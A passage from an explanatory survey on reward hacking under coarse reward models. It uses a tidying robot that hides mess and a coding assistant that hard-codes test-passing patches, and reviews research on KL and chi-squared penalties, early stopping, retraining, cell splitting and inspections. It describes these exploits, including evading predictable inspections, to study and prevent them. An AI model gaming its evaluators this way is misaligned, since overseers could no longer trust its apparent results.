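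Lang and colleagues tested belief modelling with simulated evaluators in two versions of each example. Ordinary training chose a suboptimal policy all four times, while training with the correct beliefs chose the best policy three times. It failed in the CUDA example with a 50% success rate, where the ambiguity remained. The researchers attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the theory predicted harmful ambiguity there too. The learner also received the evaluators' exact choice probabilities and beliefs, which no developer would have.

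### What would a realistic belief model contain?

People don't assign probabilities to every possible history of a computer. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that belief modelling requires belief states to be specified by hand, and that these don't carry over to open-ended tasks.

Lang and Forré propose a simpler description, in which evaluators judge how strongly a few features are present. The true return is the sum of each feature's strength times its value, and the evaluator's feedback is the same sum calculated from the strengths they believe are present. The learner can recover the true return if the feature strengths of every possible trajectory can be written as a weighted sum of the strengths the evaluator believed were present in the examples they saw.

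For instance, suppose four features of a program matter: security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. An evaluator scores four programs and misses the only vulnerability among them. The feedback then contains no information about the value of vulnerabilities, so a reward function that favours them fits it perfectly. Adding a program with a vulnerability that the evaluator notices solves the problem. The learner can then calculate the value of a vulnerability as the difference between this program's score and that of a program the evaluator believes to be valid and free of vulnerabilities. This works even though the evaluator still misses the original vulnerability, as long as the learner knows which vulnerability the evaluator noticed.

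Developers won't know the evaluator's exact features either. Lang and Forré prove that a broader belief model is good enough if it can represent every combination of return and feedback that the true model can and leaves no ambiguity. Broadening the model makes the second condition harder to meet, because a broader model's ambiguity is at least as large as the true model's. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, but their paper is purely theoretical.

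Even an evaluator who sees a whole clip of behaviour may have to guess what would happen next. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025), a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. An evaluator who expects perfect driving will prefer the short road, and a car trained on that preference may go over the edge if it drives imperfectly.

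Dandekar and colleagues bound the loss from such mistakes when the evaluator compares single steps, assuming that the evaluator answers without noise and that the trained policy follows every preference. If the evaluator's estimate of the long-run value of one action in one state is wrong by δ, the policy loses at most δ/(1−γ), where γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0.9, this is ten times δ.

In another simulation, agents crossed a grid with cliffs and made random moves at a fixed rate. When half of an agent's moves were random, its average return was −7.36 if the simulated evaluator assumed the correct rate and −8.45 if it assumed perfect control. For agents with 10% random moves, however, the average return was higher when the evaluator assumed perfect control (3.11) than when it assumed the correct rate (1.47).

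To test whether such beliefs affect real people's feedback, the researchers showed one group a video of a self-driving car handling traffic well and another group a video of the car drifting across lanes and crashing. A third group saw no video. Each group had 46 people after screening. All of them compared the same kinds of clips, in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. People who had seen the crash favoured caution more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small and neither group differed significantly from the one that saw no video. The analysis included only answers given with extremely high confidence.

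This is modest evidence that evaluators' beliefs influence their feedback. If a single video can change what evaluators assume, a belief model that fits one group may be wrong for another.

### Averaging over raters

Lang and colleagues model an evaluator who lacks information about the behaviour. Siththaranjan and colleagues study the reverse case, in which the reward model lacks information that influenced the feedback, such as who the rater was. They call this *hidden context*. The reward model has to combine different people's judgements, much as an evaluator combines all the trajectories that could have produced a log.

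Such an average can also be correct for one population and wrong for another. In the college-admissions example, suppose that information about the Pell Grant is worth 10 points to low-income users and −0.5 to everyone else. If 10% of raters have low incomes, the average is 0.55. If only 2% of the eventual users do, it is −0.29. Unlike a within-cell shift, this mismatch usually isn't caused by training, which changes what the chatbot writes rather than who reads it.

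A separate question is whether a plain average makes good use of the ratings developers collect. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) asked 39 people in Thailand to answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale, then used some people's answers to predict the distribution of the others'. One method averaged the answers and adjusted the result towards a typical distribution, and the other used a small neural network.

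When answers were reduced to two levels, the network needed almost as many people as averaging to reach the same accuracy. It needed about 44% fewer with five levels and about 54% fewer with eleven. Finer answers help the network because it can learn how each person uses the scale. For example, an unusually mild answer from a harsh rater suggests that others will be positive. Averaging, however, estimates how many people would rate something at or below a given level using only whether each answer falls at or below it.

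Kagrecha and colleagues point out that developers often ask raters how strongly they prefer a response, but then keep only the winner and train on the results in a way that effectively averages them. In a test designed to resemble this use, the network needed 29% fewer people when preferences were rated on five levels. The study measured how well each method predicted other people's opinions and did not train a policy. Better aggregation could make a reward model's scores more representative of its raters, but it couldn't supply information that none of them had seen.

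## Does keeping the policy close to its starting point prevent the exploit?

Almost no coarse reward is safe to optimise without limit, so developers usually limit the optimisation. Cell averages are correct for the reference policy, so optimising them can't lower the true reward much if the new policy behaves almost identically to the reference. How much the true reward can fall depends on how developers measure the distance between the two policies.

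### Two measures of distance

The usual measure is the KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities of each behaviour. The *chi-squared divergence* averages the ratio itself and subtracts one. For a new policy p it is

$$\chi^2(p\,\|\,\text{ref})=\mathbb{E}_p\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right]-1=\sum_x\frac{(p(x)-p_{\text{ref}}(x))^2}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}.$$

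The KL and chi-squared divergences are both zero when the policies agree, but the chi-squared divergence grows much faster when a policy makes a rare behaviour common. The tidying robot's reference policy hides the mess in 2.5% of rooms. A robot that always hides it does so 40 times as often, which gives a KL divergence of ln 40 ≈ 3.7 and a chi-squared divergence of 39. If the reference policy hid the mess a thousand times less often, in one room in 40,000, the KL divergence would rise by only 6.9, to 10.6, while the chi-squared divergence would rise about a thousandfold, to 39,999.

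### A bound for cell averages

The chi-squared divergence limits how far true value can fall below proxy value. Let s(x) be the score of the cell that contains x, and let D(x) = R(x) − s(x) be the part of the true reward that the score misses. Under the reference policy, D averages zero in every cell, so

$$V_{\text{true}}(p)-V_{\text{proxy}}(p)=\sum_x\big(p(x)-p_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)D(x).$$

Now divide the first factor by √p_ref(x) and multiply the second by it. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality says that a sum of products is never larger in size than the square root of one sum of squares times the square root of the other. This gives

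$$V_{\text{true}}(p)\ \ge\ V_{\text{proxy}}(p)-\sqrt{W}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(p\,\|\,\text{ref})},\qquad W=\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[D^2].$$

W is the within-cell variance of the true reward, averaged over the cells.

This version also charges the policy for landing in better cells more often, which does no harm by itself. To remove that charge, let q be a policy that lands in each cell as often as p but keeps the reference policy's mix inside each cell. D averages zero under q too, so q can replace the reference policy in the first equation. The same steps then give

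$$V_{\text{true}}(p)\ \ge\ V_{\text{proxy}}(p)-\sqrt{W\,\chi^2_{\text{within}}},\qquad \chi^2_{\text{within}}=\sum_x\frac{(p(x)-q(x))^2}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}.$$

The within-cell divergence equals the total divergence minus the divergence between the two policies' cell frequencies, so only within-cell shift counts.

For the tidying robot, W = 0.475 × 0.1² + 0.025 × 1.9² = 0.095. A robot that always hides the mess has a total divergence of 39. Of this, 1 comes from the change in cell frequencies, because tidy-looking rooms go from half of all rooms to all of them. The other 38 is within-cell divergence. The bound is 0.9 − √(0.095 × 38) = 0.9 − 1.9 = −1, which equals the true value.

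The match is exact because the cell has only two members, so its mix can change in only one way. The passing cell in the coding example has four members and a variance of 9.4. If hard-coded patches grow from 20% to 60% of that cell, the divergence within it is 1, and the lower bound on its true average is 6 − √9.4 ≈ 2.93, slightly below the actual value of 3.

### What the bound permits

The bound subtracts the same amount for a beneficial shift as for a harmful one of the same size. An honest robot never hides the mess, so it also differs from the reference policy inside the tidy-looking cell. Its proxy value is 0.63, so the bound is 0.63 − 0.07 = 0.56, below its true value of 0.7. Still, 0.56 is above the reference policy's 0.45, so designers who knew W could be sure that honest cleaning was an improvement.

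If the robot is trained to maximise the bound itself, the best policy cleans honestly in 96.4% of rooms and hides the mess in 3.6%, for a true value of 0.64. A KL penalty on the robot's choice of strategy never gets the true value above about 0.54, whatever its strength. But under the policy trained on the bound, hidden mess still makes up 5% of tidy-looking rooms, as it did before training. Maximising the bound stops the exploit from spreading within the cell, but it also preserves the fault that was already there.

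Designers also need to estimate W, which evaluators can't do by only looking in from the door. Someone would have to open the cupboards in a sample of the reference policy's rooms. A random sample of 100 rooms has an 8% chance of containing no hidden mess, in which case the estimate of W would be zero and the penalty would disappear.

### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a similar bound without assuming that the proxy is a cell average. The bound depends on r, the correlation between the two rewards over the reference policy's behaviour, which their definition of reward hacking requires to be positive. Write R̃ for the proxy, and σ for each reward's standard deviation under the reference policy. Let g be a policy's gain in proxy reward over the reference policy, measured in the proxy's standard deviations, and let $g_{\text{true}}$ be its gain in true reward, measured in the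 true reward's. If the policy does only things that the reference policy sometimes does, then

$$g_{\text{true}}\ \ge\ \frac{g-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{ref}})}}{r}.$$

If the right-hand side is above zero, the new policy earns more true reward than the reference policy, so by their definition it isn't reward hacking.

For exact cell averages, r measures how coarse the reward model is. Their covariance with the true reward equals their own variance, so

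$$r^2=\frac{\text{Var}_{\text{ref}}(s)}{\text{Var}_{\text{ref}}(R)}=1-\frac{W}{\text{Var}_{\text{ref}}(R)}.$$

r² is the share of the reward's variance that lies between cells. If every behaviour has its own cell, r is 1 and there is no penalty. For the tidying robot, r² is 0.2025/0.2975, or 68%.

Splitting the tidy-looking cell by the smell of polish raises r² only to about 69% and gives the robot slightly more reason to hide the mess. But the reference policy hides the mess and leaves a smell of polish in just 0.1% of rooms. A robot that always did both would have a chi-squared divergence of 999, compared with 39 for the old exploit, so the penalty discourages the new exploit much more strongly.

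The bound suggests training the policy to maximise

$$J(\pi,\tilde R)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{ref}})},\qquad \lambda=\sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

In the tidying example, λ is about 0.25. The best policy then hides the mess in about 4% of rooms and has a true value of 0.63, almost the same result as with the within-cell bound.

The method doesn't guarantee an improvement. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a problem in which some policy beats the reference policy on both rewards, yet the bound isn't positive for any policy it covers.

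### Penalising actions or visited states

Laidlaw and colleagues penalise changes in the occupancy measure, which is how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. The usual KL penalty instead compares the new policy's action probabilities with the starting policy's in each state the new policy reaches. In long tasks, small changes in these probabilities can add up to large changes in which states the policy reaches.

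Suppose a policy has a 1% chance at each step of entering a bad state that it can't leave, and training raises this chance to 2%. The KL divergence between the action probabilities is only 0.004 per step. But with a discount factor of 0.99, the share of time in the bad state rises from 50% to 66%.

Laidlaw and colleagues studied a policy that gives insulin to a simulated diabetic patient. The policy's actions stayed close to the reference policy's, giving only slightly less insulin each time, but the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. They also studied a very broad family of penalties on action probabilities and proved that none of them can guarantee that a policy with a higher penalised score earns more true reward than the reference policy.

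For a chatbot that writes one response to one prompt, the two kinds of penalty are the same. The KL versions also agree if each word counts as a separate action, because only one sequence of words leads to any given text. The two kinds of penalty can differ for an agent that uses tools, because the tools' results may be random and different actions can lead to the same state.

### Tests of the chi-squared penalty

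Laidlaw and colleagues tested their method, *occupancy-regularised policy optimisation* (ORPO), in four realistic settings and a small gridworld. They trained a second network to distinguish the new policy's steps from the reference policy's, and used it to estimate how the two occupancy measures differ.

The traffic proxy was average speed. In the pandemic simulator, the proxy left out the political damage from lockdowns, and in the glucose simulator it favoured cheap treatment over the patient's health. The chatbot's proxy was a reward model with 70 million parameters, and a model with 8 billion stood in for the true reward. In the gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes but can also stand in a sprinkler, where every tomato looks watered to it.

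The table gives median true reward over five runs, with higher numbers better. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Setting | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
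| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every policy did worse than its reference policy. The chi-squared penalty prevented this in all five settings, but the amount of improvement it allowed varied widely. It achieved 86% of the gain from training on the true reward in the glucose simulator and 11% in the pandemic simulator.

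These figures come from the best penalty strength for each method, which the researchers chose by looking at the true reward. Developers can't do that, and a poor choice can greatly reduce the score. The chatbot scored 16.81 with a KL strength of 0.025, but 12.73 with 0.008, well below its starting point. A penalty can also be too strong, as when the glucose policy scored −113.3 with the strongest chi-squared penalty on occupancy, which was also worse than the reference policy.

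In the chatbot test, the chi-squared penalty gave more consistent results than the KL penalty. Another language model compared the trained chatbots' answers with the reference policy's. Chatbots trained with the chi-squared penalty won between 52% and 54% of comparisons in all five runs. Those trained with the KL penalty won between 12% and 54%, because one run ended in reward hacking.

None of these proxies is an exact cell average, so the results are evidence about the penalty and only indirectly about coarse reward models.

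### Preparing for the worst true reward

Many different true rewards have the same correlation with a given proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. They prove that a policy's gain in true reward, $g_{\text{true}}$, is at least

$$r\,g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{ref}})-g^2}.$$

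The new term, g², reduces the penalty for policy changes that raise the proxy reward. For the robot that always hides the mess, g is 1, so the divergence falls from 39 to 38 and this bound also gives the true value, −1, exactly. The bound of Laidlaw and colleagues gives −1.22. With more than two cells, the within-cell bound can be even tighter, because it uses the fact that the average is right in every cell, not only the overall correlation.

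Liu, Sun and Zheng compared their method with ORPO in the same five settings. The last two columns give scores in standard deviations, with the reference policy at zero.

| Setting | Reference policy, true reward | ORPO, true reward | Worst-case method, true reward | ORPO, worst case | Worst-case method, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −5.3 million | −63 |
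| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Chatbot | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |
| Gridworld | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |

The new method had the better worst case in all five settings, but it earned less true reward in three of them. Every worst-case figure is below zero, so neither method could guarantee an improvement on the reference policy. The worst-case figures leave out behaviour that the reference policy never produced, for which the worst case has no lower limit.

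The result also depends heavily on the assumed correlation, r. In the gridworld, training with r = 0.4 gave a true reward of 8.24, while training with 0.1 or 0.7 gave less than 0.2, below the reference policy's 5.96. Liu, Sun and Zheng say there is no principled way to choose r when it is unknown. If developers can get true rewards for a sample of the reference policy's behaviour, they can estimate r and use the low end of the estimate. But a sample that contained no hidden mess would mislead them here too.

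### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty can fail completely if a proxy sometimes makes enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies proxies that equal the true reward plus a *heavy-tailed* error, meaning that the probability of a very large error falls more slowly than any exponential.

Suppose the error in the proxy reward exceeds t with probability 1/t² for large t. Under the reference policy, an error above a million then has a probability of one in a trillion. A policy that raises this to one in 100,000 gains at least 10 points of expected proxy reward, but its KL divergence is only about 0.00015. With even larger and rarer errors, a policy can gain the same 10 points with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed proxy there are policies with arbitrarily high proxy reward and almost no KL divergence.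 If the true reward isn't heavy-tailed, such a policy gains almost nothing in true reward. The theorem doesn't show that training will find these policies.

The chi-squared divergence of the policy in the example is about 100, so a chi-squared penalty would at least register the change.

This failure can't happen with cell averages when true rewards are bounded. An average always lies between the lowest and highest true reward in its cell, so no score can be enormous. If all rewards lie in a range of width B, Pinsker's inequality implies that neither the true nor the proxy value can change by more than B√(KL/2). The robot's rewards run from −1 to 1, so a KL divergence of 0.005 allows a change of at most 0.1.

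The same formula gives no protection at larger distances. For a robot that always hides the mess, it allows a change of 2.7, more than the whole range of rewards. Bounded rewards therefore rule out disasters at tiny distances but not ordinary over-optimisation, which the tidying robot showed under a weak KL penalty.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty makes true reward rise without limit if the true reward has no upper limit and the error has light tails and is independent of the true reward. Cell averages don't meet the independence condition, because they are too high for the worst members of a cell and too low for the best.

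To test whether real reward models' scores have heavy tails, the researchers examined the scores of two open models on random text and, for one of them, on text from a chatbot. Most of the results looked light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. They also searched for text with unusually high scores. A chatbot that produced the highest-scoring text they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from its starting point, but its average score would rise by less than 0.03.

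### Stopping early

Developers can also limit how far the policy moves from its starting point by ending training early. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule for when to stop. It treats rewards as directions in the space of occupancy measures, so the angle between two rewards shows how much they disagree. Training first moves straight towards higher proxy reward. When it reaches the boundary of the occupancy measures that policies can achieve, it has to turn, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

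The tidying robot has a turning point of this kind. At first it can replace idleness with honest cleaning, which adds 0.63 to the score per room. Once it is never idle, it can only raise the score by replacing cleaning with hiding, which adds 0.27. The rule of Karwowski and colleagues detects such slowdowns and stops training when the gain in proxy reward, per unit of distance moved, falls below a threshold that depends on the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward.

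They tested the rule on small simulated problems with known rewards. Without it, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The rule prevented the fall every time, but it often stopped training while true reward was still rising. The average loss of reward ranged from 10% to 44%, depending on the size and type of problem, and tended to be smaller when the angle was small.

Coarse rewards can make the angle between the proxy and true rewards large. For the tidying robot, subtracting each reward's mean over the three outcomes (clean room, hidden mess and visible mess) gives (0.3, 0.3, −0.6) for the proxy and (1, −1, 0) for the true reward. These vectors are at right angles, so a gain in proxy reward doesn't guarantee any gain in true reward, however early training stops. The chi-squared bound could guarantee that honest cleaning was an improvement because, unlike the angle, it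 depends on how rarely the reference policy hides the mess.

### The cost of staying close

A penalty on distance also discourages good behaviour that the reference policy rarely produces. If the robot knew an excellent cleaning technique but used it in only 2.5% of rooms, always using it would have the same divergence of 39 as always hiding the mess. He, Ye and colleagues (2025) make this objection about image generators in *GARDO*. When two images have the same score, the KL penalty keeps the rarer one rare even if it is better. As the policy improves, the penalty can also grow until it outweighs the reward and learning slows.

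He and colleagues therefore apply the penalty only to the 10% or so of images that their proxy ranks much higher than two other reward models do. This wouldn't catch hidden mess if the other models were also shown only a tidy room. The researchers also replace the reference policy from time to time with a recent copy of the trained one.

Replacing the reference policy after each round of training can undo the protection if the cell averages stay the same. With the ideal KL penalty, each round multiplies a strategy's probability by the same exponential factor, so k rounds are equivalent to one round with a penalty k times weaker. For the tidying robot with a penalty constant of 0.4, true value is 0.54 after one round, 0.48 after two, 0.10 after four and −0.81 after eight. Averages recomputed each round would at least reflect how common hidden mess had become, but hiding would still earn more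 than cleaning whenever the average was positive.

Such resets look better in experiments with language models. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that they led to policies on which the reward model was more accurate. The paper also found that a penalty that steers training towards *flat* regions, where small changes to the policy barely affect the reward, worked better than the KL penalty. It derives a link between flatness and the reward model's accuracy.

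*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes an agent that uses no reference policy. When a new experience brings an unexpected reward, the agent trains two temporary copies of itself, one with the experience and one without. It rates both by its current estimate of long-term reward and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the rating. Across four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, the agent performed about as well as one trained on the true reward. In the robot tasks, a policy that stopped learning after its initial training did much worse.

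The method needs initial data that contains no hacking, and coarse scores could defeat its test for unexpected rewards. If the agent already predicts a reward of 0.9 for every tidy-looking room, a room with a hidden mess that also scores 0.9 won't trigger the test, and the agent will learn from it unchecked.

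## Which changes to the reward model help?

Penalties on policy change limit how often a policy uses an exploit, but the exploit still gets the highest score. Developers can also change the scores by collecting fresh feedback, splitting mixed cells, scoring cells pessimistically or combining several reward models.

The table shows each change applied to the tidying robot, whose original reward model gives 0.9 to every room with no visible mess. Honest cleaning succeeds 70% of the time, hiding the mess always succeeds, and doing nothing earns 0 in every row.

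| Reward model | Score for a clean room | Score for a hidden mess | Cleaning earns | Hiding earns | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original average | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.9 | Hiding |
| Average recomputed for a robot that always hides | −1 | −1 | −0.7 | −1 | Nothing |
| Cell split after inspection | 1 | −1 | 0.7 | −1 | Cleaning |
| Reward of the cell's worst member | −1 | −1 | −0.7 | −1 | Nothing |
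| Mean of five models trained on the same averages | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.9 | Hiding |

Only splitting the cell, so that clean rooms and hidden messes get separate scores, makes honest cleaning the best choice. As long as they share a score, hiding the mess is best if that score is positive and doing nothing is best if it is negative, regardless of how the developers set it.

### Fresh feedback

When a share f of the tidy-looking rooms contain hidden mess, their average true reward is 1 − 2f. Re-averaging therefore leaves hiding as the best choice until half of these rooms contain hidden mess. Above half, doing nothing is best. A robot that does nothing produces no tidy-looking rooms, so developers get no new labels that could raise the score again.

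Gradual retraining has a less abrupt result. The table adds fresh averages to the earlier example of training in rounds. In that example, each round's policy becomes the reference for the next, and the KL penalty constant is 0.4.

| Rounds of training | True value with the original average | True value with a fresh average each round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
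| 8 | −0.81 | 0.05 |
| Limit | −1 | 0 |

With fresh averages, the robot ends up cleaning honestly in 59% of rooms and hiding the mess in 41%. Half of its tidy-looking rooms then contain hidden mess, so the score is zero and the incentive disappears. Re-averaging prevents the worst outcome, but the robot still does worse than the reference policy, whose true value was 0.45.

Developers can also change the average without collecting new labels, by reweighting the comparisons they already have. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proposes giving more weight to old comparisons whose responses have become more likely under the current policy. This can't help if evaluators looking from the door gave every tidy-looking room the same rating, because reweighting equal ratings doesn't change their average.

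The paper's summarisation tests used a large reward model in place of human judgement. A 1-billion-parameter model's win rate against reference summaries rose from 62.9% with ordinary training to 73.6% with two corrections. But the reweighting was very weak, because the researchers raised the weights to the power 0.001 to limit noise. A pair that had become a million times more likely therefore counted less than 2% more. They also moved the KL penalty's reference to the latest policy. In a single-run comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%, so about two-thirds of the gain may have come from the new reference.

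New labels can do more than update a group's average score if the reward model can distinguish good behaviour from bad within the group. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi ran four rounds of feedback and training on small language models in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). In each round, a 7-billion-parameter reward model compared the latest policy's answers for 1,000 instructions. True reward fell below zero in the first round once the KL divergence passed about 200, but by the fourth round it stayed positive even at high divergence. The gains levelled off after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained in every version.

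Training each reward model on the labels from all rounds so far worked best. More data explains only part of the benefit, since reward models trained on just the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than those from the first round. Restarting the policy from its original state each round also helped, because policies that had already over-optimised were hard to repair.

### Updating the reward model at every step

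*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updates the reward model alongside the policy. It trains on mathematics problems with known answers. For each problem, a rule-based checker picks a correct response from the policy's attempts, and another language model rewrites it to reach a wrong answer. The reward model then learns to score the correct version higher.

The checker suits this job because it rarely accepts wrong answers. In a preliminary test, 345 of the 360 responses it accepted were correct. It rejected 204 of the 549 correct responses, but the method needs only one correct response per problem.

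The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward used in training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 54.6 | 38.5 |
| Checker's verdict | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| Fixed reward model | 29.2 | 24.8 |
| Updated reward model | 58.0 | 42.7 |

(The paper gives 38.9 as the average for Qwen with the fixed reward model, but its five benchmark scores average 29.2.)

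With the fixed reward model, accuracy collapsed around step 120 of the Qwen run while the reward rose to nearly 1. With an updated reward model, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept improving. But this model beat the checker by only half a point, so the checker alone would have prevented the collapse.

These updates teach the reward model to tell right answers from wrong ones, which is closer to splitting a group of behaviours than to recomputing the group's average score. They can't teach it to penalise unsound reasoning that reaches the right answer, because the checker may pick such a response as its correct example. The experiments cover only small models and a task with a reliable checker.

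### Splitting cells

Splitting a cell requires information that the reward model lacks. For the tidying robot, somebody has to open the cupboards in some of the rooms. Suppose inspectors visit a random share q of rooms and give each its true reward, while other tidy-looking rooms still score 0.9. On average, hiding then earns 0.9 − 1.9q and cleaning earns 0.63 + 0.07q, so cleaning earns more once q exceeds about 14%.

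If the designers scored any hidden mess they found at −10 instead of −1, inspecting 2.5% of rooms would be enough. A mistaken inspection would then lower an honest robot's score much more. Both schemes also fail if the robot can predict which rooms the inspectors will visit.

When there are many cells, developers have to choose which to split. The gap between true and proxy value is a sum over cells, and the size of each cell's contribution is at most

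$$P_p(C)\times \text{shift}(C)\times \text{spread}(C).$$

P_p(C) is how often the trained policy produces a behaviour in the cell. The shift is the share of the cell's probability that has moved between members, and the spread is the difference between the highest and lowest true rewards in the cell. For a robot that always hides the mess, the bound is 1 × 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, which equals the actual gap. If every patch from the coding assistant passes the tests and hard-coded patches grow from 20% to 60% of them, the bound is 1 × 0.4 × 8 = 3.2, slightly above the actual gap of 3.

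A cell is therefore worth splitting if the policy visits it often, its mix of behaviours has changed, and those behaviours may differ greatly in value. Splitting is less urgent if the mix hasn't changed, even in a very mixed cell, or if the behaviours are equally good.

Developers can often estimate the shift without new labels by using records that the reward model doesn't use. If the robot logs each time it opens a cupboard, developers could train a classifier on the log to distinguish the trained policy's tidy-looking rooms from the reference policy's. Evaluators should first inspect the rooms that the classifier scores as most typical of the trained policy. Developers do need labels to estimate the spread, because the log doesn't show whether the robot was hiding rubbish or putting away clean plates.

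Evaluators need fewer inspections to find an exploit after it has spread. If 5% of tidy-looking rooms contain hidden mess, they must inspect 59 at random to have a 95% chance of finding the mess, but only four if 60% of the rooms contain it.

Splitting also leaves fewer labels for each new cell. Suppose evaluators have inspected 500 tidy-looking rooms, including 25 with hidden mess, and the noise in each label has a standard deviation of 1. The standard error is about 0.04 for the original average and 0.2 for hidden mess alone. An error of 0.2 is small enough to separate outcomes two points apart. To reduce it to 0.05, evaluators would need 400 labels for hidden mess, which means inspecting about 8,000 tidy-looking rooms chosen at random.

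### Repairing a proxy reward

Developers can also keep a proxy reward and learn a correction to it. The method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* trains a policy on the current reward, then has evaluators compare its trajectories with a reference policy's. This concentrates their comparisons on behaviour that training has made common. A neural network learns a correction for each transition, and the process repeats.

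When a comparison contradicts the proxy, developers could raise the reward for the preferred trajectory or lower it for the other. The method favours lowering by penalising corrections to the preferred trajectory, since reward hacking usually exploits scores that are too high. If the original proxy already ranked the pair correctly, the method penalises corrections to both trajectories. The penalties shrink over successive rounds in case the proxy has other kinds of error.

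For the tidying robot, the correction would lower the score for hidden mess if it could use the contents of the cupboards. If it could use only what is visible from the door, it would lower the scores for hidden mess and clean rooms by the same amount.

The researchers tested the method in the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato-watering simulators that Laidlaw and colleagues also used. The method matched or beat every alternative they tried, including learning a reward from scratch, and its policies outperformed the reference policy in all four simulators. In the tomato task, the correction can apply specifically to moves into the sprinkler, where dry tomatoes look watered.

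Longer training on the repaired reward did no harm in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually made results worse in the glucose task. Simulated evaluators with access to the true reward made the comparisons, so the tests don't show what happens when people don't notice the exploit.

The paper also proves that once a further round leaves the policy unchanged, the policy is at least as good as the reference policy. This is because evaluators have by then compared the two policies, and the repaired reward matches their answers. The proof assumes that evaluators give noiseless answers about every pair of possible trajectories and that the reward can match all of those answers. A mixed cell breaks the second assumption. If clean rooms and hidden messes share a score, the reward can't match the answers of informed evaluators, who prefer a clean room to a visible mess and a visible mess to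 a hidden one.

### Pessimistic scores

Scoring a cell by its worst member removes the tidying robot's reward for the exploit, but also its reward for cleaning. This pessimistic scoring is more useful when the policy has a safe alternative in another cell.

Suppose the coding assistant can hand a bug to a human programmer, which is always worth 3. The cell of passing patches averages 6, so ordinary training favours submitting a patch, and the assistant may start submitting hard-coded patches worth 0. If the reward model instead gives every passing patch a score of 0, the assistant always hands the bug over. This prevents the exploit but gives up clean fixes worth 8.

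A milder option is to use a lower quantile, such as the reward that 10% of the cell's members fall below. But a quantile ignores how bad the members below it are. Only 5% of tidy-looking rooms contain hidden mess, so the 10% quantile of that cell is 1, which makes hiding mess more attractive than the average of 0.9 does.

Scoring a cell by the average of its worst members avoids this problem. If training makes no member more than k times as common within the cell, the cell's true average can't fall below the average of its worst 1/k under the reference policy. This is because the most harmful shift within that limit makes the worst 1/k exactly k times as common, so that they fill the cell.

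The worst third of the passing patches averages 2.5, and the worst half averages 4. If hard-coded patches triple from 20% to 60% of the cell, the true average is 3, which is above the guaranteed minimum of 2.5. A score of 4 would let the assistant keep submitting patches, but 4 is a safe lower limit only if no kind of patch more than doubles its share. How pessimistic the score should be therefore depends on how large a shift within the cell it needs to guard against.

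Direct evidence for pessimistic cell scores is lacking. The closest experiments take the lowest score from several reward models, which protects against errors that at least one model avoids.

### Ensembles

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained groups of five reward models on the same data, varying only the random starting values and the order of the data. A larger reward model supplied the labels, and in some runs the researchers made a quarter of them wrong.

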